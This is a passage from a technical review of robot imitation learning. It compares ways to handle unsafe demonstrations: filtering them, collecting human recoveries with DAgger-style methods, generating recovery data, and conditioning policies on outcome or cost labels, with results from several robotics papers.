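2. Let the robot attempt the task using versions of the policy saved at several points in training, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Train small neural networks to predict, from the robot's state at one moment, whether the attempt will succeed. Each network learns from the attempts of one saved version, and the researchers keep the network that best predicts the attempts of the last version.
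4. Run the chosen network on every state in each human demonstration and average the predictions. Discard the demonstration if the average is no higher than the network's average on the attempts it learned from.
5. Train a policy on the demonstrations that remain.

If it weren't tested on another version's attempts, the network could learn quirks of one version that have nothing to do with the demonstrations. In a simulated task where a robot arm puts a square nut on a peg, the full method succeeded 94.4 percent of the time, averaged over six mixtures of demonstrations. The success rate was 88.5 percent without this test and 79.9 percent for the policy trained on all the demonstrations.

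Demo-SCORE discarded between 16 and 67 percent of the demonstrations on that task, depending on the mixture. The filtered policies also beat two methods that used the robot's attempts without deleting any data. Adding the successful attempts to the training data gave a success rate of 88.2 percent, and keeping all the demonstrations and attempts, with success or failure as an extra input, gave 87.1 percent.

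On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, filtering the demonstrations raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points, though the size of each gain is uncertain because each policy had only 30 trials. In a harder task, the robot had to take a cup from a dispenser, fill it with jellybeans and deliver it. The policy trained on all the demonstrations never finished, while the one trained on the filtered set finished in 20 percent of trials.

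Chen and colleagues point out that a human reviewer could easily miss the differences between the demonstrations Demo-SCORE discarded and those it kept. In a marker pickup task, the filter tended to remove demonstrations in which the robot gripped the marker by the edge of the cap. In a strawberry pickup task, it tended to remove approaches from above and keep those from the side.

This is good evidence that more demonstrations can make a robot worse, but it concerns task success, not safety violations. The filter may also penalize recoveries. If the robot usually fails after a spoon slips, the network will learn to associate the arm's position after a slip with failure. A demonstration of a person recovering from a slip passes through the same positions, so its average predicted chance of success will fall. A short recovery in a long demonstration may not matter much, but a long one could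 lead the filter to discard the demonstration because the robot hasn't yet learned how to recover.

In the square-nut task, removing short stretches instead of whole demonstrations kept nearly all of the gain, with a success rate of 93.4 percent. However, this method could still remove the recovery itself.

### Filtering last

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Demo-SCORE may reduce the range of states the policy can handle. They therefore recommend it for post-training, when a developer tunes a policy for a particular task, but not for pre-training, when the policy first learns from broad data. This is probably the most defensible version of the case for clean data, because the policy learns from messy recordings, including recoveries, before it learns its default behavior from clean ones.

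TraC similarly clones the entire dataset before it learns to prefer the desirable trajectories. When Gong and colleagues skipped the cloning stage in BulletSafetyGym, average reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. But they didn't try cloning only the safe data, so the benefit of this stage may have come from the extra training rather than from the unsafe trajectories.

It is also unclear how much of the early training the policy retains after the final stage. If the final stage contains no recoveries, nothing in it reinforces that skill, and the policy could lose it if the stage is long enough. A developer could test for this by starting the robot in states that require recovery and comparing how often it recovers before and after the final stage.

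## The case for recording human recoveries from real failures

A developer who deletes unsafe trajectories can replace the lost recoveries by recording new ones. On the windy road, when the driver's habits caused seven in ten excursions, filtering raised crashes from 1 to 1.5 per thousand steps because the imitator then escaped only half of its excursions. If the developer keeps the filter but adds recordings of people steering back from the edge, and these raise the escape rate to 90 percent, crashes fall to 0.3 per thousand steps, fewer than with the original or the filtered data alone.

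The new recordings can start when the car is already in danger, so they don't have to include the mistake that put it there, such as a glance at the phone.

### Asking an expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the best-known method for collecting data on a learner's own mistakes, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). Plain behavior cloning trains only on states the expert visited. DAgger adds the states the learner visits:

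1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act and save the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

If the first policy drifts 30 centimeters to the left, the expert labels the images from that drift with a turn to the right, and the second policy trains on them. If the second policy drifts in some other way, the expert labels those images in the next round. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

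An early policy can make clumsy mistakes that later ones won't repeat, so the expert may waste effort labeling them. DAgger therefore allows the expert to share control while the data is being collected. In round i, the acting policy is

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\,\pi^{*}+(1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

where π* is the expert, π̂ᵢ is the current learner, and βᵢ is the probability that the expert's action is the one carried out at a given step. It usually starts at 1 and shrinks.

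Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct steering for each image. Plain cloning did not improve as the player recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and it never fell after 15 rounds.

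They found the same problem in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its data had no examples of getting free when pressed against one. The clone sometimes ended up in that position and often stayed there. More expert play didn't help, but DAgger's later rounds included these positions, and the learner eventually learned to get free.

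The Mario test also showed that a learner's mistakes can be repetitive. When the learner had full control from the second round on, the early data filled up with Mario stuck in the same place. Halving the expert's share of control each round instead raised Mario's average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

These experiments are good evidence that more clean demonstrations don't always fix a lack of recoveries. But the policies were simple linear models, which may generalize worse to unfamiliar states than a modern network does. Falls were also harmless, unlike crashes in real driving, because the game put the kart back on the track.

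### Letting a person take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger is poorly suited to human experts. It is dangerous because it puts a half-trained policy in control of a real machine, such as a car. It may also degrade the expert's labels, because people steer by watching how the car responds. If her steering has no effect on the car, she gets no feedback. If control keeps switching between her and the policy, the car seems to respond late, and she may start to overcorrect, so that her labels partly reflect her reaction to the apparent delay.

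In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the policy drive and takes over when she judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. She steers it back to safety without interruption, then returns control to the policy. The training data consists of ordinary demonstrations plus her actions between each takeover and handover. These actions form whole recovery demonstrations, whereas in DAgger the car can continue to the left even when the label is "turn right".

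Kelly and colleagues compared the two methods and plain cloning on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked vehicles roughly 30 meters apart. All three started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labeled steps, and then went through five rounds of training, each adding about 2,000 labeled steps. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others, measured by collisions and road departures per meter. In its last round, the expert took over so rarely that he or she contributed fewer than 2,000 labels.

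DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had a larger share of control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering lag had degraded the expert's labels. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of lag from the effect of collecting different states.

The takeovers also provide information about risk. Kelly and colleagues built their policy from several neural networks and measured its doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log to get a threshold, because they expected the latest takeovers to be the most informative about the final policy. They suggest that a car could eventually use such a threshold to switch to a more cautious controller. Clean demonstrations don't record when a person would have stepped in.

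### Broad data first, polished data last

A developer with enough ordinary recordings might not need to collect recoveries on purpose. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe a general-purpose robot model, built at the company Physical Intelligence, that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They argue that a model won't learn to recover from mistakes if it is trained only on high-quality data, because such data rarely contains mistakes, and won't learn to work efficiently if it is trained only on lower-quality data.

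They therefore used both kinds of data in sequence. They first trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of varied robot data, including their own recordings of 68 tasks on seven types of robot. They then tuned it for particular tasks on smaller, curated sets that showed the work done consistently and fluently. The simplest tasks needed about five hours of this data and the hardest needed 100 or more. They hope the robot will imitate the curated data when things go well and use recoveries from the broad data when they don't. Chen and colleagues likewise advise filtering only in the final stage of training.

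Black and colleagues present the claim about recovery as an intuition. In their experiments, the pre-trained model often beat the same model trained only on data for the new task, sometimes by a factor of two. But the pre-training data also contained more objects, scenes and movements, any of which could explain the gain. A direct test would repeat pre-training without the recoveries, which would take a lot of compute at this scale.

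The recipe also relies on the broad data containing enough recoveries. π0's training mixture includes DROID, but fewer than 4 percent of the DROID episodes that Hu and colleagues sampled contained a recovery.

### Going back before trying again

Hu and colleagues treat recovery as a skill to record deliberately. Their method, RaC, starts with a policy trained on full demonstrations. An operator then watches the robot and takes over with a virtual-reality controller when it seems about to fail. After each round of interventions, the researchers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far.

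The operator follows two rules. The first is to recover and then correct, by moving the robot back to a familiar state before completing the step that was going wrong. To help, the researchers overlay the camera view with a map of where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations. The second rule is to end the episode as soon as the intervention ends. Otherwise, the robot would reach later steps from states the operator had helped to create, and the operator might spend time on situations the robot won't reach alone.

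Operators don't naturally produce many recoveries. In a simulated assembly task, operators working without the first rule recorded three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell in later rounds. With the rule, the ratio of correction to recovery stayed between 1:1 and 2:1.

Hu and colleagues expect recovery to be easier to learn than finishing the step. In shirt hanging, for example, the robot can try again from almost any position with the shirt on the table and the hanger above it, but very few positions put the hanger inside the collar. A robot that has learned to return to one of those starting positions can keep trying after it fails.

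A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Let p be the chance of completing a step from a familiar state, and q the chance of getting back to a familiar state after a failed attempt. If the robot can retry as often as it likes and each attempt is independent, its chance of eventually completing the step is

$$p+(1-p)q\,p+\big((1-p)q\big)^2p+\dots=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)q}$$

With p = 0.6 and no recoveries, the robot completes a task of five such steps about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). With q = 0.9, each step succeeds about 94 percent of the time and the whole task about 72 percent. To match that without retries, the robot would need to complete each step on its first attempt 94 percent of the time. With q = 0.5, the whole task succeeds only 24 percent of the time, so the recoveries have to be reliable.

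The assumption that attempts are independent is optimistic, since a robot that misjudges where the collar is may miss it the same way every time. Retrying also can't help after an irreversible failure, such as a broken glass.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real tasks with a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container lid and packing a takeout box. Because full demonstrations took a lot of work to collect, shirt hanging was the only task where they compared RaC with a policy trained only on full demonstrations. RaC was at least twice as data-efficient. It also beat their version of HG-DAgger, which beat full demonstrations. In the simulated task, even the second rule alone improved on HG-DAgger.

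That result is weaker evidence about Kelly and colleagues' driving method than it may seem, because their expert was already steering back to safety.

The count of human data also slightly understates the human effort RaC requires. When the robot finished a task without help, the researchers added the whole episode to the training set without counting it as human data. These episodes need no demonstrator, but someone still has to watch them in case the robot fails.

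Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds made more recoveries in their successful attempts and succeeded more often overall. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the later policies had also trained on more data of every kind.

Hu and colleagues compare RaC with ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier project from another laboratory. RaC hung the shirt in 78.3 percent of trials after training on five hours of data. ALOHA Unleashed reported 75 percent on a very similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at about 89 hours by assuming one minute each. Both projects used the same kind of child-size shirts, hanger and rack, but different robots and models.

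With 60 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for RaC's success rate is about 66 to 87 percent, so RaC may be no better at the task than the earlier policy. The difference in data is much larger. The earlier policy trained on 89 hours of demonstrations, nearly 18 times as much as RaC, and that figure leaves out its demonstrations with messier shirts. But nobody can say how much of that difference is due to recoveries rather than the hardware, the model or the operators. The twofold gain within one laboratory is a safer guide to what the recoveries contributed.

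### Recording recoveries without a robot

*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery more directly by starting the robot in a failed state. The four tabletop tasks were inserting a brush into a tube, sweeping up trash, seating a disk in a groove and stacking cubes. In a typical failed start, the robot held the disk near the groove after missing it.

They also tried a cheaper source of data that required no robot. A person wearing cameras on her head and wrists set up a failure and recorded herself fixing it with her own hands. The table shows success rates averaged over the four tasks, each based on 80 attempts in total. "Hand" means a recording of a person's own hands.

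| Training data for each task | Success from nominal starts | Success from failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 hand successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 hand recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same 100, plus 300 hand successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| The same 100, plus 300 hand recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
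| The same data, with the full EgoRecovery method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

The robot completed the tasks more than a third of the time from a nominal start but never from a failed one. This is the clearest evidence in this section that training on clean data can leave an imitator unable to recover from failure. Adding 50 robot recoveries to the training data raised the success rate for failed starts to 52.5 percent. It also improved the rate for nominal starts, possibly because the robot could now fix mistakes it made during the task.

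Ge and colleagues didn't test a policy trained on 100 robot successes, though the policy with robot recoveries had 100 robot recordings and the first policy had 50. Without robot recoveries, the 300 hand successes made no difference to recovery. This suggests that extra data isn't enough, although a robot learns less from hands than from another robot's movements. Once the data included robot recoveries, adding hand successes raised recovery from 52.5 to 65 percent, so part of the later gain probably comes from having more data of any kind.

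A robot can't copy the motion of a human hand directly, because the hand has different joints and grips differently. The full method therefore extracts only four numbers from each short stretch of a recovery, describing how much movement remains and how it is spread over time. The robot has to learn the direction and the grip from its own recordings. A second part of the network estimates when the robot is in trouble and limits the influence of these numbers to those moments. When the researchers left this influence on all the time, success from nominal starts fell from 80 to 70 percent. Recovery training can therefore interfere with ordinary work if the policy applies it when nothing has gone wrong.

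Hand recordings are much faster to make. Counting setup, resets and discarded attempts, an operator produced about 49 robot recoveries or 517 hand recoveries an hour. A developer with the 50 robot recoveries could add 30 more in 37 minutes, which raised the recovery rate from 52.5 to 60 percent. Adding 300 hand recoveries instead would take 35 minutes, and this raised the rate to 85 percent with the full method.

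But hand recordings couldn't replace robot recoveries. With only 20 robot recoveries and 600 hand recoveries, the full method reached 75 percent. Ge and colleagues also trained each policy only once, so the smaller differences between methods may not be reliable.

### What recoveries cost

Recording a recovery takes an operator slightly longer than recording a success if she can set up the failure herself. In Ge and colleagues' tasks, operators recorded 62 successes an hour on the robot, compared with 49 recoveries. If she has to wait for the robot to fail, collection can take much longer, and it slows down as the policy improves. A policy that fails every ten minutes provides six recoveries an hour, while one that fails every ten hours takes 60 hours of watching to provide the same number. The rarest failures, which may be the most serious, are the hardest to collect this way.

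Staging failures avoids waiting for real ones, but Hu and colleagues warn that invented failures may not resemble those a policy produces. Ge and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they trained the robot on staged failures and then tested it on new failures from the same families, such as other ways of missing the same groove. They acknowledge that their findings apply only to related failures. A stronger test would be to train one policy on staged failures and another on failures the robot had produced itself, then count how often each recovers during ordinary work.

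Recordings of real failures can also lose relevance, because they cover the mistakes of the policy that was running at the time. Retraining may change those mistakes, so the operator has to watch for failures again. Hu and colleagues ran six to ten rounds on their real tasks. If a developer later switches to a different model, some of the recorded recoveries may start from states the new policy never reaches.

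The danger of real failures also limits what an operator can record. A robot can drop a plastic lid many times without harm, but an operator can't safely let a car drift into real traffic to record the recovery. Kelly and colleagues used simulated obstacles when they tested their method on a real car, and a safety driver monitored the car throughout. They say the method is unsuitable for settings where a person can't quickly spot danger and react.

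Even when an operator can react in time, her caution limits which recoveries are recorded. If she always takes over when the car is half a meter from the guard rail, the recordings contain no recoveries from closer than that. If she waits longer, she captures harder recoveries but risks a crash. An imitator driving alone has no operator to take over, so it may reach the states that were too dangerous to record. Developers who need examples from those states usually have to create them artificially.

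## The case for generating recovery examples from clean data

A developer who can produce recovery examples without real danger can delete unsafe recordings and lose little. Engineers have tried to generate such examples since the early days of neural networks that steer vehicles. Their methods differ mainly in how they create situations that require recovery and how they find the right action for them.

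### Moving the camera

The easiest method makes a car appear out of place while a person drives it normally. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes one version, in which software shifted and rotated the road images so that the van seemed to be up to 1.25 meters to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees.

The software corrected the steering with a simple geometric rule. It assumed that the driver was aiming for a point a fixed distance ahead, and it calculated the steering that would bring the displaced van to the same point. Suppose the point is L meters ahead on a straight road, and the van appears d meters too far to the right but still faces forward. An arc to the left reaches the point if its curvature is

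$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{2d}{L^2+d^2}$$

With L = 20, a van that is 1 meter out of place needs a gentle turn with a radius of about 200 meters.

Bojarski and colleagues used real photographs for some of their displaced views. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account of the project, the side cameras recorded the view the center camera would have had if the car had been further left or right in its lane. Software can shift a picture of a flat road quite accurately, but it distorts parked cars and trees unless it has data on their shape and distance.

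Neither Pomerleau's paper nor the one by Bojarski and colleagues compares training with and without the displaced views, so neither shows how much those views helped.

### Disturbing the controls

A developer can also push the car off its line while a person is driving. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla and colleagues (2017) had a person drive through a simulated town while a computer sometimes added noise to the steering. If the noise pushed the car left, the driver steered back to the right. The imitator trained on the driver's steering and not on the noise, so it could learn to recover without learning to drift.

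The driver drove for two hours, with noise in only about 12 minutes. Without those 12 minutes, the network completed 56 percent of its test drives in the town where it had trained and 22 percent in a new town. Codevilla and colleagues report that adding even a small amount of noisy data improved performance dramatically. The noisy minutes were a tenth of the data, so the extra data alone probably explains little of the gain. But the driver found strong noise exhausting, which limits how much of this data one person can record.

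The right amount of noise depends on the imitator. Demonstrations recorded with too little noise cover only states the demonstrator would have reached anyway, while too much noise leads to states the imitator is unlikely to visit. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) therefore matched the noise to the imitator's error. They recorded demonstrations with some noise, trained an imitator, measured how far its actions were from the demonstrator's, and adjusted the noise for the next recordings.

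*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), which builds on DART, sets out the mathematics. In round k, the noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ_k². The harm from the mismatch between the imitator's states and the recorded ones is at most

$$H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{imitator}}\,\|\,p_{\text{noisy demonstrator}}\big)}$$

where each p is a distribution over trajectories. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the noisy demonstrator's trajectories predict the imitator's, and it is zero when the two distributions match. This is closely related to the total variation argument for filtering, because δ is never larger than the square root of KL/2. The factor H appears because an episode of H steps can add up to H units of loss if each step adds at most one.

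DART looks for the noise that makes the imitator's actions most likely. Since the imitator's own trajectories aren't available while the demonstrator is recording, it uses the noisy demonstrator's trajectories instead. For a single control such as steering, the best variance is

$$\sigma_k^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat\pi_k(s_i)-a_i^{*}\big)^2$$

where π̂_k(s_i) is the imitator's action in state s_i and a_i* is the action the demonstrator intended. If the imitator's steering is typically wrong by 2 degrees, the demonstrator drives with random disturbances of about 2 degrees.

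Noise of this size does little harm during recording. In one of the hardest simulated tasks, controlling a humanoid body, it reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5 percent. The half-trained policies that DAgger ran on the same task received 80 percent less reward than the demonstrator. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed 62 percent better on average than plain cloning.

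### Staging collisions on paper

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at the self-driving company Waymo, found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples of real driving were not enough to train a reliable driving model by imitation. They altered recorded drives to create synthetic collisions and departures from the road.

A path that ends in a collision is useless as a demonstration, so Bansal and colleagues added terms to the training objective that penalize undesirable events and encourage progress. To penalize a collision, the software only has to detect it, which is easier than knowing what a skilled driver would have done. But the developer has to decide in advance which events are undesirable.

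The ablations supported each change, and the resulting policy drove a real car. However, the penalties rely partly on the altered drives for examples of bad events, so it is hard to credit the improvement to either one alone.

### Finding a way back from successful recordings

Some researchers leave the imitator unchanged and build a separate policy that returns it to familiar states. *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations*, by Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, uses a method called RECO to do this. In its main example, a taxi in a small grid world has to pick up a passenger and drop her off. If the taxi is on a square that no demonstration visited for this passenger and destination, a demonstration for a different passenger may still have crossed that square and shown which moves are possible there.

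RECO joins the recorded moves into a map, ignoring the passenger and destination. It then plans the shortest route to a state from which it can copy a demonstration for the current passenger. If no such route exists, the taxi asks a person for help.

RECO only works if the details it ignores don't affect the moves. It can safely ignore the passenger's location, which doesn't change where the walls are. If it also ignored the taxi's north–south position, it might plan a route through a wall.

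In a world with 500 possible states, a plain imitator still asked for help in 60 percent of episodes after 150 demonstrations, while the best version of RECO needed almost no help after about 80. But RECO's advantage depends heavily on how much of the state space the demonstrations cover. In a second task, where an agent steered around walls, a plain imitator did nearly as well as the expert after about 1,000 demonstrations that started from anywhere, and RECO had no noticeable advantage.

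Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, applied a similar idea to a real robot arm. They estimated how densely the demonstrations covered each position of the gripper. Their recovery policy, π_R, moves the gripper in the direction in which this density rises fastest. The robot's action is a blend,

$$\tilde\pi(s)=\bar\rho\,\pi(s)+(1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s)$$

where π is the cloned policy and ρ̄ is close to 1 in familiar states and close to 0 in unfamiliar ones. The clone does most of the work when the arm is on a familiar path, and the recovery policy takes over as it strays.

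The method turns a direction in the density map into a movement using a network trained to convert camera images into gripper positions. Training this network required six recordings of the arm moving around freely, in addition to the demonstrations, but none of them had to show a recovery.

| Test | Completed by the clone | Completed with the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a small bin and drop it into a larger one | 25% | 55% |
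| The same, with recorded actions misaligned by one step | 0% | 50% |
| The same, after a push to the gripper at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Push the small bin to the larger one | 20% | 25% |

The arm recovered well after being pushed, but Reichlin and colleagues had placed the bin where the cloned policy could normally complete the task. The recovery policy hardly helped on the pushing task.

### Letting a robot fail in simulation

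In a simulator, a robot can drop a box thousands of times without breaking anything. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, used this to turn one human demonstration into thousands of trajectories for a two-armed robot. Their method, PGDG, works as follows:

1. Move the object to new starting positions and shift the demonstrated arm movements to match.
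2. Vary the movements at random, run them in the simulator and discard the attempts that fail.
3. Favor successful attempts that stray a moderate distance from the demonstration. Those that barely stray teach little about recovery, and those that stray furthest are close to failure.
4. Remove near-duplicates, and use the remaining attempts to guide the next round of variations.
5. After the last round, take the states furthest from the demonstration and search for better actions that still lead to success.

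The robot had to rotate a medium-sized cardboard box in three different ways and pass a bar. Policies trained on PGDG's data succeeded in 78 to 97 percent of simulated trials, depending on the task, compared with 38 to 70 percent for policies trained only on data from step 1. On one of the box tasks, a real robot's success rate rose from 35 to 82 percent.

Some of this gain may be unrelated to recovery. Shifting a movement to a new position can make the hands touch the box slightly too early or too late, so the data from step 1 was a weak starting point for fast tasks. The number of trajectories doesn't explain the gain, though, because adding more without removing near-duplicates didn't reliably help.

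In *InfraVLA*, Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) generated recovery examples from a policy's own mistakes. Their robot crossed a simulated warehouse using its own camera and four ceiling cameras, which showed whether forklifts were blocking the aisles. They ran the trained policy from points near where the robot had to choose a route until it strayed more than half a meter from the demonstrated path. A planning program with a map of the warehouse then took over from a randomly chosen moment during the drift and drove the robot back. They kept only the return for training.

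| Training | Reached the goal | Took the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| Extra training on demonstrated choices of route | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| The same extra training, half of it on 6 recoveries | 100% | 91.7% |
| The same extra training, half of it on 24 recoveries | 100% | 95.8% |

Six recoveries had a surprisingly large effect. Vierling and colleagues found that the original policy had learned a false cue. In the demonstrations, every crossing to the opposite aisle began with the same slight turn, so a small accidental turn could make the robot cross even when the aisle ahead was clear. The recoveries broke the link between turning and crossing, and the policy began to rely on the ceiling cameras. The result therefore shows the value of training on a policy's own mistakes, but only part of that value may come from learning to return to the path. The evidence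 is also limited to one training run per policy.

### Whether the errors match

A generated error is useful only if it prepares the imitator for states it will reach. DART matches the average size of the imitator's errors, but errors of the same size can lead to very different states.

Suppose a driver removes a tenth of the car's distance from the lane center at every step, while random noise moves the car by about 1 centimeter in either direction. The car's position then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 centimeters. An imitator that copies these corrections perfectly but also drifts 1 centimeter to the left at every step settles 10 centimeters left of center. This is more than four standard deviations out, where random noise almost never takes the driver, so the recordings contain almost no examples that would help an imitator with a consistent bias.

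Results from 2026 differ on how closely the generated errors need to match the trained policy's own. Vierling and colleagues report that recoveries from staged starting points made performance worse, though they give no figures. Dai and colleagues generated their data without using the trained policy and still saw large gains. However, their simulated tests used the same ranges of starting position, weight and friction as the generated data, so the variations were likely to be relevant.

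A broad spread of errors may be enough if the developer knows what conditions the robot will face. If the policy has an unexpected behavior, like the warehouse robot's needless crossings, she has to run the policy to find it. Running it in simulation avoids the danger of recording real failures, but this works only for failures the simulator can reproduce.

### Whether the supplied action is right

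Noise injection has an advantage here because a skilled demonstrator sees the disturbed state and responds to it. Most of the other methods rely on a rule or a model, which can be wrong. A geometric rule that steers a car back to its lane doesn't account for whether another car is now in the way. The recovery policy in *Back to the Manifold* moves the gripper toward familiar positions, even if a glass is in its path.

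Testing an action in a simulator shows only that it works under simulated physics. When Dai and colleagues moved to a real robot, most failures occurred because the box slipped. The simulator treated the box as rigid, but real cardboard bends at the edges, so the robot could lose its grip using movements that held the box securely in simulation. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* describes a similar problem in driving. Tuning for better simulation results made the car drive worse on real roads until the team found and fixed the cause.

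The success test can also be too lenient. PGDG counts a box rotation as successful if the box ends up at the right angle, so a movement that crushed a corner on the way would pass. Filtering generated data by outcome has the same weakness as filtering recordings by outcome. In their survey of safety in robot manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety.

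### From small deviations to large ones

Most of these methods generate modest errors. Pomerleau's rotated images put the van at most 1.25 meters out of place, DART adds noise only as large as the imitator's usual error, and PGDG favors attempts that stay within a moderate distance of the demonstration. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces recoveries near the original movement and won't discover entirely new ways to do the task.

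Small corrections can still prevent large deviations. In another of Vierling and colleagues' warehouse tasks, the robot reached its goal every time even without recovery data, but its closest distance to a shelf averaged only 0.71 meters. Training on recoveries raised that average to 1.27 meters, near the 1.47 meters in the demonstrations. A policy that fixes its errors early faces fewer emergencies, so small recoveries may be all it needs when its own errors cause most of its problems.

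Generated recovery examples are less useful when an outside disturbance causes the error. On the windy road, a gust pushes the car from the center to the edge in one step, so the imitator has no chance to correct a smaller drift first. If the generated examples stop a meter short of the edge, the imitator has to extrapolate.

Large deviations may also require a different kind of action. If a car's front tires lose their grip on an icy bend, the driver may have to straighten the wheel before she can turn again. The geometric rule would call for a sharper turn as the car slid wide, and an ordinary camera image wouldn't show that the tires had lost their grip. Shifted images of ordinary driving therefore can't replace a real recording of a driver regaining control on ice.

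## The case for keeping every trajectory and labeling its outcome

A recording of a driver regaining control on ice is hard to replace, so a developer may want to keep it even if the drive broke a safety rule. Outcome labeling gives the model each recording's result as an input during training. The developer can later request good results, so the model need not copy the mistake that caused the skid.

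### Requesting a good result

The best-known version is return-conditioned behavior cloning. Write g(τ) for the return of trajectory τ. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, g(\tau)\big)$$

over all the trajectories, good and bad. Suppose careful drivers score about 90 and careless ones about 40, and they take the same bend at different speeds. The network can learn both ways of driving, and a request for 90 selects the careful one.

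Filtering is a special case. Let z be 1 if a trajectory passes some test and 0 if it fails, train with z as the extra input, and always set z to 1 in use. If π₀(a | s) is how often the demonstrators took action a in state s, the resulting policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, z=1)=\pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(z=1 \mid s,a)}{P(z=1 \mid s)}$$

An action becomes more common if trajectories that took it passed the test more often than the average for trajectories from the same state. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula with a requested return in place of the test.

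For example, suppose drivers at the edge of the windy road turned firmly 80 percent of the time and escaped in 95 percent of those attempts. The rest of the time they turned gently, and escaped in 70 percent of those attempts. Their overall escape rate was 90 percent, as before. If nothing later in the drive depends on the turn, a policy set to "no crash" turns firmly 0.8 × 0.95/0.9, or 84 percent, of the time, and its escape rate rises to 91.1 percent.

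Given unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly, training on every labeled drive and then requesting one without a crash gives the same policy as deleting the crashes and cloning the remaining drives. With limited data, keeping the crashes can help because the network can learn from them how to read camera images and how the car responds to steering. Labels also let a developer change the request later without retraining. The extra data doesn't always produce a better policy, though. In the square-nut task, a policy trained on demonstrations filtered by Demo-SCORE beat one trained on every demonstration and attempt with a success label.

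### Which label a recovery gets

If the developer labels the whole 40-second drive "unsafe" because it came too close to the guard rail, the 40 pairs that show the return get the same label as the 30 that show the drift. The training data then has no "safe" examples this close to a rail, so when the imitator gets there with its input set to "safe", it has to extrapolate, much as it would if the developer had deleted the drive.

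A step's label works better if it describes only what happened from that step onward. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), by Liu and colleagues, gives each step two such labels, the reward and the cost still to come. The network also receives the last ten steps of states and actions. In use, the developer sets starting targets, such as a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, and the software subtracts rewards and costs from them as they occur.

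Suppose each step at the road edge costs 1 and a crash costs 100. At the edge, a driver who steers back and has no more trouble has a remaining cost of 1, while one who crashes has a remaining cost of at least 100. Using the remaining cost as the label separates successful recoveries from failed ones, even in drives that had already exceeded the cost limit.

The developer still has to choose the starting target carefully. If she requests a total cost of 0 and a gust pushes the car to the edge, the target is still 0, but every recording from the edge has a cost of at least 1. One step later the target is −1, which no drive can achieve. A target of 10 leaves room to recover, but it may also encourage risks, because some drives reached a cost of 10 through the drivers' own choices. Liu and colleagues found that CDT's actual cost closely followed the target. That helps the developer adjust a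 policy, but she can't reserve the allowed cost for emergencies.

### What the cost labels achieved

Adding a cost label to an ordinary Decision Transformer didn't make it safe. One problem is that a developer can request a combination no recorded trajectory achieved, such as a very high reward at no cost, and the policy may then earn the reward by exceeding the requested cost. Liu and colleagues therefore created extra training examples by matching each impossible pair of targets they picked with the most rewarding trajectory that stayed within the requested cost. Training on these examples taught the network to fall short on reward instead of exceeding the cost.

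The table gives averages for the five running and circling tasks on which Liu and colleagues compared different clones. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only safe trajectories | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Full CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the extra examples | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
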